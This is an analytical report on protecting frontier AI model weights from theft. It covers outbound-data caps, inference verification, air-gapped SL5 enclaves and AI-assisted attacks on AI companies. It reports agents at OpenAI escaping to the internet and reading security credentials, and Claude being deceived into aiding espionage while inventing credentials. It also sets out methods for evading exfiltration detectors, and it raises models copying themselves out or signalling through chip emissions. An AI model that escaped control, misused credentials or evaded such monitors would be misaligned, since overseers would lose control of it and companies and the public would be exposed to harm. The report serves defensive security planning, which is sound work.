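In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit the rate of outgoing traffic. The controls are partly a way to detect theft, since security systems can block traffic that looks unusually heavy. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until it would be very difficult to finish stealing the weights before being detected. In a February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, the company claimed only that the controls make stealing "multi-terabyte model weights"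 slower and easier to detect. It put state attackers and sophisticated insiders outside the scope of its protections.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, requires hardware to enforce a cap on outbound data at the boundary of each weight enclave, as RAND's SL4 does. The draft says this assumes the weights are "substantially larger than required outputs" crossing the boundary, and that a company for which this is untrue needs other controls. It does not specify those controls or the size of the cap.

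The draft's primary use case is an AI company approaching fully automated research. Such a company has the most reason to cap outbound data but also the most agents writing text.

### How long a theft would take

The time a theft takes depends on three quantities:

*T* = *S* / (*f* × *C*)

Here *S* is the size of the weights, *C* is the cap and *f* is the share of the cap that a thief can use unnoticed. If *C* must cover everything the agents write, it grows with the number of agents.

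A rough example assumes that the weights are two terabytes and that each agent writes 50 tokens a second, at four bytes per token. The 30,000 agents that Anthropic had running at once in August would then need an outbound cap of 6 megabytes a second. A thief who could use all of it would have the weights in about four days, while one limited to 1 percent of it would need 386 days. A million agents would need 200 megabytes a second, which cuts these times to about three hours and 12 days.

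These sizes are illustrative. Real agents would write less on average because they spend much of their time waiting for commands to finish, but the cap has to allow for busy periods. At this rate, 30,000 agents would write about 520 gigabytes a day. *Text compression can help secure model weights* (Rinberg, 2026) very roughly estimates that OpenAI produced one terabyte of text a day, so one company's internal agents could plausibly write about half that much.

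The thief can also shrink the file size *S*. Companies already run some models at a quarter of their original size, and a thief can compress the weights much further because the model doesn't have to work until someone repairs it after the theft. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a small model sixteenfold, then retrained it on about 0.01 percent as much text as its original training used. The model lost 1.6 percent on a general knowledge test.

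| Agents | Size of the stolen file | Time if the thief uses the whole cap | Time if the thief uses 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 2 terabytes | 3.9 days | 386 days |
| 30,000 | 500 gigabytes (a quarter) | 23 hours | 96 days |
| 30,000 | 125 gigabytes (a sixteenth) | 5.8 hours | 24 days |
| 1 million | 2 terabytes | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 1 million | 500 gigabytes | 42 minutes | 2.9 days |
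| 1 million | 125 gigabytes | 10 minutes | 17 hours |

Brown and colleagues think larger models may compress a hundredfold or more. For the largest model they studied, however, they showed only that the compressed weights stayed close to the originals. The sixteenfold result is therefore safer to rely on, though it comes from a model with only 1.5 billion weights. The thief would also have to compress the weights inside the company without anyone noticing.

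The left-hand times overstate the danger, because a thief who used the whole cap would crowd out all legitimate traffic. Rinberg agreed, in reply to a reader, that someone would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for a day. But a cap that allows for busy periods leaves spare capacity in quiet ones. If the agents in the example used only 4 of their 6 megabytes a second, a thief could use the other 2 without slowing them down and finish copying the weights in about 12 days.

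The more slowly the company can respond, the longer it needs the theft to take. In July, OpenAI took nine days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, longer than the four days in the example. In September, its staff took two and a half hours to stop a run, almost as long as the three hours.

Brown and colleagues calculate how slowing a theft raises the chance of detecting it. If a company has a fixed chance *p* of detecting the thief each day, a theft lasting *T* days goes undetected with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. At a 1 percent daily chance, a four-day theft succeeds 96 percent of the time and a 386-day theft about 2 percent. In practice, the daily chance would vary, since a thief who takes more data is easier to notice.

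The 30,000 agents in the example would use up RAND's suggested yearly allowance for SL4, 100 gigabytes, in under five hours. A company can't meet a limit like that just by trimming waste, so most of what its agents write would have to stay inside the boundary.

### Sending less text across the boundary

Customers need to receive the text they pay for, but a company can decide where its own agents' text goes. Much of that text is reasoning for the agent's own use, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing it before a response crosses the boundary. If this cut the text by 90 percent, *C* would fall to a tenth of its value and every time in the table would be ten times as long. A thief who could use the whole cap would then need 39 days to steal the weights from a company running 30,000 agents, and 28 hours from one running a million.

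However, security staff need that reasoning. METR's investigators relied on it to reconstruct the July attack. The company would therefore have to keep the logs and the monitoring software inside the boundary and send investigators in to read the logs. Greenblatt suggests storing everything inside and releasing only passages that a monitoring model flags.

The cap limits only outgoing data, so an agent can read a whole code repository without using any of the allowance. Rinberg estimated that the agents and other AI tools used by about 20 colleagues working on AI safety take in about 20 times as much data as they produce.

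Experimental results can also stay inside until a program has summarised them. If a company tests a new model on 100,000 questions and each answer is 1,000 tokens long, the answers take up 400 megabytes, while a table of scores takes up a few kilobytes. But the program that marks the answers then has to run close to the weights, where a company wants as little code as possible.

Companies can make text that must leave much smaller. They can keep a copy of a weaker model on each side of the boundary, use it to predict the stronger model's text word by word, and send only enough information to correct the predictions. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) found that this shrinks ordinary chat to about 9 percent of its size when the weaker model has been adapted to the subject. On mathematics and coding problems, asking the stronger model to rewrite its answer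 briefly before compression reduced the text to about 3 percent. At 3 percent, a million agents would need only 6 megabytes a second, the same as 30,000 agents without compression.

A short rewrite does not reproduce the original wording, which is fine for an answer to a question but could cause problems for a program or a log in which every character matters. The 9 percent figure is more realistic for those, though it may not hold for text unlike the chats the researchers tested.

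The most drastic option is to let the stronger model send only a plan. In the SL5 draft, weaker models outside the enclave carry out the plan and write the long code and commands. The company has to be able to tolerate the theft of those weaker models, since the outbound data limit does not protect them.

It is unclear how much this would reduce quality. Rinberg and Carrell's team tried an extreme version in which a small model, Claude Haiku, attempted a problem and then asked the larger Claude Opus ten yes-or-no questions. The answers total ten bits, about a thousandth of the size of a typical full response. On easier tests, Haiku then solved 23 to 72 percent of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku alone could not. On harder tests, it solved 7 to 38 percent of such problems.

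Those figures overstate the method's benefit. Haiku often did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, which suggests that much of the gain came from extra thinking. On one set of school mathematics problems, it recovered 23 percent with Opus's help and 19 percent without it. On a set of competition problems, it did slightly better without Opus. These were also short problems with checkable answers, whereas a research plan may leave many decisions to whoever carries it out. If the weaker models keep asking questions, the stronger model has to send more text.

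### Checking the text that leaves

A company can also reduce *f*, the share of the cap that a thief can use. A thief who controls the server would try to send out the weights disguised as ordinary responses, so the company needs to know whether the model would have produced each response.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check whether a model's responses are being used to smuggle out its weights. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the company can repeat the choice if it records the prompt and the random seed. A separate, trusted server reruns a random sample of the responses and compares the results with the text that was sent out. Even uncompromised servers don't match exactly, because their chips add numbers in varying order and round them slightly differently. The check therefore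 estimates how likely each difference is to come from rounding and flags the unlikely ones.

On a model with 30 billion weights, this limited a thief to less than 0.5 percent of the traffic. The researchers estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. If *f* is 0.5 percent in the earlier example, the theft takes about 770 days with 30,000 agents and 23 days with a million.

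These results come from models with 3 to 30 billion weights. The method assumes that the checking server works as intended, that nobody alters the records, and that the thief cannot predict which responses the company will check. In July, agents at OpenAI read credentials that the company's security monitoring used. Agents that administer the checking system, or steal an administrator's credentials, could break all three assumptions at once.

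False alarms are another problem. The paper gives a false-alarm rate below 1 percent in its summary and 0.01 percent in its main text. The 30,000 agents produce 1.5 million tokens a second. If the company checked everything, even the lower rate would produce 150 false flags a second, so someone has to decide how many flags justify an alarm.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first token that the 2025 method rates as dangerous. In simulations, this rule falsely flagged at least 98 percent of honest series of 250 responses. The 2025 paper did not specify how to combine flags over time, so the result shows a problem with the simplest reading of that paper but doesn't refute the method.

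Their own test first measures how often honest responses contain suspicious differences, then adds up evidence across responses. It keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 percent, as long as the prompts, the model and the software stay the same as in the first measurement. This condition is hard for a research company to meet because it changes all three often. The test raised no false alarms and caught the simpler of two simulated thieves every time, typically within 6 to 14 responses.

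A better-informed thief who sent less data often escaped detection. On one of the four models, the test never caught this thief, even at the highest rate tried, about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, a thief would need about 11 years to send out two terabytes of weights through the text of 30,000 agents. With a million agents, it would take about four months, or one month if the thief first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size. The simulations covered only 250 responses, and more traffic might have exposed the thief. The researchers also warn that rates this low do not prevent the theft of small secrets such as passwords, which would get out almost immediately.

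### Traffic too large for a useful cap

Some research produces far more data than writing text does. To study a model's internals, researchers record the numbers it computes for each token. Saving 10,000 numbers from a single layer at two bytes each takes 20 kilobytes per token, while the token's text takes four bytes. Thiergart and colleagues therefore put this work inside the enclave, along with training and running the model. Speech or video that models produce for people outside also adds to the volume, and it has to leave the enclave.

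The cap also has to apply to all copies of the weights combined. If ten sites each hold a copy and each has its own cap of 6 megabytes a second, a thief who controls all ten can take a tenth of the file from each and finish ten times as fast.

Training one model at several sites is even harder to reconcile with a cap. The sites have to exchange updates, which can be as large as the model itself, so a link that carries a full update every day could carry the weights in a day, and no estimate of *f* helps much. The SL5 draft bans direct network links between enclaves and requires transfers above the cap to go on encrypted storage devices that people physically move. It acknowledges that training across sites may then be infeasible. Its one speculative example of how it might work is reinforcement learning in which the sites synchronise once a day by exchanging drives.

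## Keeping automated research separate from the weights

An outbound data limit still lets a thief take the weights out slowly. Cutting the outside connection would prevent this, and in 2024 RAND made a completely isolated network part of SL5. RAND exempted the copies that serve customers, who expect to reach frontier models online. A company that uses its best model mainly for its own research could keep that model offline without losing any sales.

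### Why a research model can stay offline

In the SL5 Task Force's draft standard (version 0.1, March 2026), Thiergart and colleagues argue that as a company approaches fully automated research, more of its models' value comes from internal research and less from customers. A model that helps build its successor is valuable even if no customer uses it, and the employees and agents who do use it can all work on the company's own network.

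Anthropic already keeps one of its strongest models for internal use, which is a partial precedent. The model's weights do not have to be online for customers, although nothing suggests that it runs on an isolated network.

A company could isolate its research model but might not want to. Research is expensive, and customers pay for much of it, so a rival that sells access to its best model may earn more and buy more chips. The isolated company could instead sell a smaller model, perhaps one trained on the isolated model's answers, but it would have to carry the smaller model's weights out of the isolated network on a drive. Every release would therefore create an authorised route for a very large file to leave, and an insider could try to put the wrong file on the drive. To prevent this, two people would have to confirm the drive's contents before it left, for instance by comparing the file's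 cryptographic fingerprint with the one on record.

The sixth assumption therefore still holds for models a company sells, but not for those it keeps to itself. The draft covers only the models a company keeps, and the network it describes contains nothing the public can reach.

### Enclaves inside an isolated network

The design has four parts, with the strictest rules closest to the weights.

| Part | What happens there | Main rules |
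|---|---|---|
| Staging area | Data and software arrive from outside | Physically separate from internal systems; nothing moves on until it passes screening |
| Isolated network | Staff and agents do most of the research | No outside connection; access only from secure rooms |
| Confined environments | Agents run their experiments | Few privileges; code may run without full human review |
| Weight enclaves | The company trains, runs, fine-tunes and studies its protected models | Only tested and signed code; hardware caps the output; each enclave stays in one building |

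The isolated network can cover several sites, including an office in San Francisco. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one does not expose it. Every terminal is in a room built to the standards US intelligence agencies use for secret material. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned, and two people with the company's highest clearance must be present at all times. Anyone without that clearance needs an escort.

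The weight enclaves are inside this network and contain every system that needs direct access to the protected weights, including the systems for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. Only software on an approved list can run there. Staff test each program and sign it with a secret key, which attaches a cryptographic mark. If anyone alters the program, the mark no longer matches and the machine will not run it. The AI chips themselves check signatures, even on the small operations within a larger job. The draft also bans interactive coding in the enclaves, so neither a person nor an agent can type a command, look at the result and try another.

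Thiergart and colleagues want research to stay fast, so the rules are looser outside the enclaves. Agents there can write and run experimental code without waiting for human review, as long as the code stays in a confined environment. The company decides which models are dangerous enough to need an enclave, and the others can also run outside.

### One experiment from idea to result

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether presenting training data in a different order makes a model learn faster. Under the draft's rules, the work could go like this:

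1. The researcher types the question at a terminal in a secure room. It travels over the isolated network to an enclave, where the company's best model is running.
2. The model designs the experiment. Its reasoning stays in the enclave, and only a short plan crosses the capped boundary.
3. Weaker models outside the enclave turn the plan into code. An agent runs the code in a confined environment and trains two small models on data already inside the network, one with each ordering.
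4. The measurements go back into the enclave, where the best model can read the full logs and ask for the experiment to be repeated with changes.
5. After perhaps dozens of rounds, the model sends the researcher a summary of a few kilobytes.
6. If the new ordering works, the company will want to use it in its next large training run. That run takes place in an enclave, so people have to test and sign the new training code first.

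Agents can go through steps 2 to 5 without waiting for anyone. If one idea in a hundred reaches step 6, people have to check one of every hundred programs that agents write. This is the strongest feature of the design, because people need to check only the small share of code that touches the weights.

Step 3 relies on the small models staying weak. An agent that finds a much better training method might produce a model strong enough to need protection, with its weights outside any enclave. The company therefore has to limit each experiment's computing power or test models before they become too capable. Step 4 lets unreviewed code send text to the best model. An attacker could attempt prompt injection by planting instructions in a log, so the logs need screening too.

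In OpenAI's July incident, the agents reached the internet through a flaw in the server that supplied their software packages. On an isolated network, the same flaw would have given them control of that server but no connection to Hugging Face. They could still have left one another notes on it and broken into other machines on the network. Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against states to overlap substantially with defences against models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out. But version 0.1 contains no measures specifically for such models.

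### Research that needs the weights

The six steps work well for research that uses a model's answers, but badly for interpretability, the study of a model's internals. Interpretability researchers need the numbers inside the model and often work by trial and error. They record what one layer computes, notice something odd, change a line of code and look again. In an enclave, each change would need another round of testing and signing.

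If 20 agents each need one new interpretability program a day, they will need 600 a month. At the careful pace assumed earlier, with two people reading each program, 50 reviewers could check 75 a month, one-eighth of the number needed.

The company could reduce this load by signing one general program and letting researchers change only its settings, such as which layer to record. But if the settings can describe any calculation, researchers are effectively writing unsigned code, and if they allow only a few standard measurements, researchers will keep needing new programs signed. Researchers could also do their exploratory work on a weaker model outside the enclave and take only finished programs inside. But the strongest model may have features that the weaker one lacks, and those may be the most important to study.

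Fine-tuning fits the design better because the program usually stays the same between runs, so staff can sign it once and reuse it with many datasets. The risk then moves to the data, which nobody signs and which can change how the model behaves.

The company could also let agents test and sign the code. Signing would then keep pace with the research, but an attacker who misled the signing agent could get a program into the enclave with a valid signature. Agents could reasonably do the testing while people keep the signing keys, although tired people might still sign whatever the agents recommend.

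### Getting packages and data in

Agents use software packages, documentation and research papers from the internet, which they cannot fetch from an isolated network. Under the draft, everything from outside goes through the staging area. Automated screening looks for malicious code and for text or data designed to manipulate a model. Anything it flags goes into quarantine, where a person decides whether to release it. If the screening flags too much for people to read, the company may review only a sample. The company also records which version of the screening software checked each item, so it can recheck old items when the software improves.

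Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening cannot reliably stop sophisticated attackers. They list this as an open problem and say that solving it would take breakthroughs that may not come. The problem matters more as agents, which are vulnerable to prompt injection, do more of the work.

Agents also choose packages less carefully than people do. Intelligence Community News points out that a coding assistant recommends packages based on what existed when it was trained, so it cannot tell a real package from an imitation published last week under a nearly identical name. A developer who typed the name by hand also checked it unintentionally, and nothing has replaced that check.

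An isolated network could help with this problem. The company could import a large set of packages in advance and let agents install only from that set. It could also wait a few weeks before importing anything new, to give others time to discover malicious packages. Agents would lose access to the newest software, but most experiments don't need it. The main drawback would be having to screen a large collection, much of which nobody would ever use.

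Determined attackers have crossed air gaps before. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists digital access to isolated networks among the ways to reach sensitive data. RAND cites press reports that Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, got in through hacked suppliers and with help from a mole. Someone stealing weights would also have to get a very large file out, so isolation protects weights from theft better than it protects research from interference.

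### Chips that cannot yet protect themselves

An AI chip is controlled by an ordinary computer, called the host. If an attacker takes over the host, the weights are safe only if the chip can protect them by itself. The draft requires the chip to keep the host out of its memory, reject any firmware that its manufacturer hasn't signed, and encrypt what it sends to other chips. The chip must also resist physical tampering, because it has to decrypt the weights to use them.

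Current chips fall short of this. On NVIDIA's Blackwell, memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area of the host's processor rather than on the AI chip. The commercial versions are also not claimed to resist someone with physical access to the machine.

Another weakness is that an attacker who compromises the host may be able to copy the weights out by running approved operations in a particular order, even if each operation is harmless by itself and has a valid signature. The draft suggests that the chip could check the whole sequence, as a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC does. The company could also merge operations into larger blocks and verify that no combination of blocks can leak data. Neither method is proven for the range of work a company would do in its enclaves. Interpretability may again be the hardest case because its researchers keep inventing new sequences.

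Chips also give off faint radio signals, and the draft raises the possibility that an advanced model could vary its computation to send messages through them. It requires shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The draft gives no example of a model doing this, but shielding also stops spies from reading the signals, so it is useful even if the more speculative threat never occurs.

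A company can install racks fairly late, but manufacturers have to design security features into a chip before they fix its layout. AI companies must therefore ask for these features years ahead.

### What companies have promised and done

People from the leading companies helped write the draft. Its acknowledgements name the chief information security officer (CISO) of OpenAI, the deputy CISO of Anthropic and a former CISO of Google DeepMind. According to the same page, being listed does not imply endorsement, so their participation is not a promise to build anything.

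Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes how the company will manage the risks of more capable models. Version 3, from February 2026, requires the company to publish a roadmap with goals for security and other areas. Anthropic calls these goals public targets "against which we will openly grade our progress" and says they are not hard commitments. The policy also includes measures that Anthropic thinks the whole industry should take but says it cannot commit to alone.

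Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) records that by 2 April the company had chosen and begun two projects it calls "moonshot R&D". According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), it met a goal on testing its safeguards against misuse almost three months early, on 6 October, but that goal was unrelated to protecting weights. Anthropic redacts parts of the public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, although all full-time employees, the board and the trust that oversees the company can read the full version. So outsiders can see that the company met a goal without always knowing what it involved.

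*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, finds little in the policy likely to constrain the company in any important way. It considers the commitments on automated research especially weak, but gives some weight to the regular risk reports and to the rule that senior executives, the board and the trust can block major advances. Isolation is expensive and easy to postpone, so these checks could matter a great deal for it, but only if someone with a veto is willing to hold back a model until its enclave is ready.

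OpenAI acted mostly in response to incidents. After July it restricted access to its checkpoints, isolated risky test code and reviewed jobs using Astra before letting them resume. Since 1 October it has trained its latest models without internet access.

These measures resemble the draft's confined environments. The main difference is that OpenAI cut off internet access for certain training runs, whereas the SL5 design cuts it off for the entire research network, including the terminals where people work. An agent that escapes from its run at OpenAI may therefore still find a connected machine nearby. OpenAI's experience is still evidence that a leading company can train its best models offline when it has to.

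People also disagree about how much protection automated research needs. *The Checklist*, an essay on what succeeding at AI safety will involve, suggests that early transformative AI would need protection against all but the most sophisticated state attacks. A commenter objected that this is roughly SL4, which would be too weak for something states would want so badly. The objection is persuasive if a model can automate research, because a state would mount a top-priority operation to steal it.

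### Two dates in 2028

The task force aims for companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If the option to activate SL5 were ready on 1 January 2028 and OpenAI used it immediately, activation could take six months under the task force's target. The protection might then arrive in July, four months after the automated researcher. If the option were ready at the end of 2029, the gap would be more than two years.

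Either date could slip, and OpenAI will judge whether it has met the target it set. But the SL5 Task Force says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a web page about the project, that on the current path companies will probably automate AI research before any of them reaches SL5. RAND estimated in 2024 that the missing measures would take about five years, which also points to 2029.

Version 0.1 therefore concentrates on things that take years, mainly buildings, chips and staff vetting. A company can write a new access rule in a week, but it cannot quickly add shielded racks and secure rooms to an ordinary data centre. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the task force is now building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier companies. The Substack post *Securing AI from exfiltration* mentions another group, the Intelligence Security Lab, that is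 developing highly secure clusters.

A company that starts late could at least protect its newest model first. One enclave with a small isolated network would need fewer chips and secure rooms than securing the whole company, and would protect the weights that thieves want most. This helps only if the company keeps every checkpoint inside the enclave from the beginning, because a copy made earlier on the ordinary network would remain exposed.

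### Whether isolation slows research too much

Thiergart herself gave many of the arguments against strict isolation in 2025. She said that dividing information as finely as US intelligence programmes do would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies, that government clearances take too long, and that few top engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, security teams at AI companies want better protection but are also trying not to slow development.

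The draft addresses some of these complaints. It lets engineers work from city offices over encrypted links, uses private vetting instead of government clearance, and doesn't require human review for most experiments. But researchers in the secure rooms would still work without phones or web searches, and a second cleared person would always be present.

Automation makes the remaining drawbacks of isolation easier to accept, since agents can work on an isolated network without inconvenience and could continue overnight. But people still choose the questions and approve the important changes. If research moves only as fast as those decisions, isolation that slows people down will slow the whole company, however many agents it runs. A company could measure the effect by having one team work on an isolated network for a month and comparing its results with those of a similar team outside.

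A rough calculation shows how much of a slowdown in research might be acceptable. Suppose a company is 12 months ahead of its rivals and plans a two-year research programme. If isolation makes research 20 percent slower, the programme takes 30 months and the company loses half its lead. If a theft would wipe out the entire lead, isolation is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of theft by more than 50 percentage points. If isolation makes research only 5 percent slower, the delay is about five weeks, and a reduction of about 10 points is enough.

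The calculation overstates what a theft costs the company, because a rival also needs chips to use the stolen model. It leaves out the harm a thief could do to everyone else. A company has less reason to consider that harm, but it is a strong argument for isolating sooner.

The task force proposes preparing now and accepting the slowdown only when a company decides it is necessary. This avoids years of inconvenience, but the right moment may be hard to recognise. A company whose research suddenly accelerates would have to spend up to six months activating SL5 while its models were improving fastest. SL5 could not recover weights stolen during those months, so the company would have to start activating it before it was sure that its models could automate the research.

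## Attackers and defenders who use AI

An isolated network takes years to build, so its designers have to guess what attackers will be able to do when it is finished. RAND grades attackers partly by headcount and budget. These were a fair guide to ability in 2024, because finding unknown software flaws and running a long intrusion took experts, who were scarce. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of Abundant Security, estimates that until last year only a few thousand people could find such flaws, according to 张's *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. Attackers can now pay to use AI agents that have some of this skill.

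### Ten people doing the work of a hundred

If agents do 80 percent of the labour in an attack, ten people can do the work of fifty. At 90 percent, they can do the work of a hundred, which on RAND's scale gives a criminal group at OC3 the labour of a state-sponsored operation at OC4.

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes how a group that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. The attackers had persuaded Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing. Claude sometimes invented credentials or presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results.

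The estimate is Anthropic's own, and it measures how much work the AI did, which may differ from how much skill it replaced. If only an expert can do the remaining 10 percent, a group without an expert gains much less from the AI.

Newer reports suggest that attackers' use of AI has spread, though they are harder to check. Investigators recovered more than 1,000 sessions in which an intruder directed Claude and Codex agents through real break-ins that the intruder described as authorised tests, according to VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft*. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* briefly mentions an August 2026 attack on Taiwan's government that hackers linked to China reportedly ran with AI from beginning to end.

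Labour is only part of what a state brings to an operation. An AI agent can work out which engineer to approach and draft the messages, but the engineer still has to agree. A person still has to enter the building, open the server or tamper with a chip on its way from the factory. A state can intercept a telephone company's traffic because it is a government. Agents make none of this much cheaper, but they do lower the cost of collecting undisclosed software flaws, which used to be a speciality of states.

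AI therefore changes some parts of RAND's scale more than others. If agents let OC3 attackers carry out a software attack that only OC4 attackers could manage before, a company at SL3 needs a measure that RAND reserves for SL4. The company could drop a level even if its own security stays the same. Measures against break-ins and planted staff can stay at roughly the levels RAND assigned them.

### Tests of autonomous attacks

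The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried to measure how much of an attack a model can carry out alone. It built a simulated company network called The Last Ones and divided a complete takeover into 32 steps, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. According to LLM Pentest Papers, a site that summarises security research, the model gets a computer with standard attack tools and a fixed number of tokens.

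AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives April 2026 results for a simulated network attack. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to take over the whole network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. By May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system.

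Within weeks, two companies had models that scored about the same on a set of expert-level tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent of them and Mythos Preview passed 68.6 percent. Even if one developer restricts its model, attackers may soon have another that is about as good.

Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, calculated from AISI's April figures that a human expert would do the same job as the AI more cheaply, quickly and reliably. That argument has since weakened, because the AI's success rate rose from 30 to 60 percent within about a month, reducing the average number of attempts per takeover from 3.3 to 1.7. If the cost per attempt is unchanged, the cost per takeover has halved.

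A more serious problem is that AISI's network has no security staff watching it, and nothing happens to the model when it sets off an alarm. Suppose a model succeeds in 30 percent of attempts, and in another 20 percent the defenders notice and lock the attacker out for good. The other half fail unnoticed, and the attacker tries again. The attacker eventually gets in with probability 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2), or 60 percent. If the defenders instead notice and lock the attacker out in 60 percent of attempts, this falls to 33 percent. With nobody watching, the same model always gets in if the attacker can afford enough attempts. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the model would perform against a well-defended company, as AISI points out.

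AISI also tracks how long a task models can complete, measured by the time an expert would need. The tasks are shorter exercises in finding and exploiting a weakness. AISI timed experts on more than a third of them and used expert estimates for the others. It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of tasks that AI models can complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, and leaving out any one model gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, which take experts eight to twelve hours, on every attempt. AISI can't tell whether this is a one-off jump or a faster trend, partly because it has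 so few long tasks.

Over two years, a task length that doubles every eight months grows eightfold, and one that doubles every 4.7 months grows 34-fold. AISI warns against reading its curve as a forecast, but a company that takes two years to build a defence should design it for attackers more capable than today's.

Spending more on tokens also improves the results. AISI caps its shorter tasks at 2.5 million tokens to keep models comparable, and says that this understates what the models can do. On the simulated networks, models were still improving at 100 million tokens. An attacker can therefore gain ability by spending more, without recruiting anyone, which the OC budgets did not account for.

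In September 2026 OpenAI classified its own model GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. Astra was the first OpenAI model at this level. Under the April 2025 version of the framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI restricts Astra's full cyber abilities to selected users, but someone who stole the weights would escape that restriction and could use the model to attack another company.

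### Three researchers and an AI model

In July 2026, before Astra's release, three researchers from Hacktron AI, which sells AI-assisted security testing, showed how far a small team could get inside an AI company using publicly sold models. They were taking part in OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

On 23 July, researchers at Hacktron found a flaw in the third-party software that runs OpenAI's discussion forum, according to Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic offers to qualified security professionals failed over several sessions to turn the flaw into a working attack. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day the new model had succeeded. Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026) quotes Hacktron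 as saying that on 25 July the team took over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and could then reach internal code repositories.

Employees can connect ChatGPT to other services, so Hacktron thinks an attacker might also have reached Slack and emails. Its researchers say they stopped once they saw they could reach sensitive data. As proof, they used an employee's account to suggest a harmless edit to a file in OpenAI's main repository, and nobody accepted it.

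OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500 and, according to Tom's Hardware, fixed the problems within 14 hours of the report. It said one flaw was in the forum software and the other in its own systems. It narrowed what the forum's sign-in tokens could do and cancelled the affected ones. Its review found "limited reads" of information about private repositories and of code changes. The weights are apparently stored elsewhere, so a thief would still have had to find them, get permission to read them and move them past any limit on outgoing data.

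Cost is the most useful detail of this case for judging RAND's scale. TechRadar's *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours* quotes Hacktron as saying that the OpenAI attack took "a few days for an agent, and just a few hours of human time". The attack was part of a two-month project that tested several companies and used less than $3,000 of tokens. RAND's OC4 budget works out at about $8,300 per person per month. At that rate, six person-months would add $50,000, so testing all the companies would cost about $53,000. This is about five times the OC2 budget and a twentieth of the OC3 budget.

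The researchers' skill still mattered, because they found the weakness, chose the target and directed the work throughout. NDTV's *OpenAI Hack In Under 72 Hours* adds that they did much of the later work with OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol. Hacktron sells AI security tools and gains from the publicity, but its chief technology officer plays down the team's abilities, describing it as three people with Claude and Codex subscriptions. Criminals may not need Anthropic's approval to get similar tools. According to 张, the security company ThreatDown found comparable accounts on sale in criminal forums for as little as $800.

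In NDTV Profit's *Researchers Used Anthropic's Claude To Hack Into OpenAI*, Hacktron concludes that AI is removing the "security through complexity" that software used to have. The attack supports this, because the researchers failed to exploit a flaw with one model and then succeeded with its successor a day later, against the same target, although OpenAI's defences had not weakened.

### Whether defenders gain more

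Defenders can use AI labour too. *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* (Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, 2024) argues that many good security practices are rare because they take too much human attention. AI could supply that attention by monitoring everything employees do, limiting each person's access to what they need, and doing sensitive tasks so that fewer people have to be trusted with them. AI can also search a company's code for flaws and rewrite it in safer programming languages. Defenders have some advantages in finding flaws because they have the source code and can search it without worrying about being caught.

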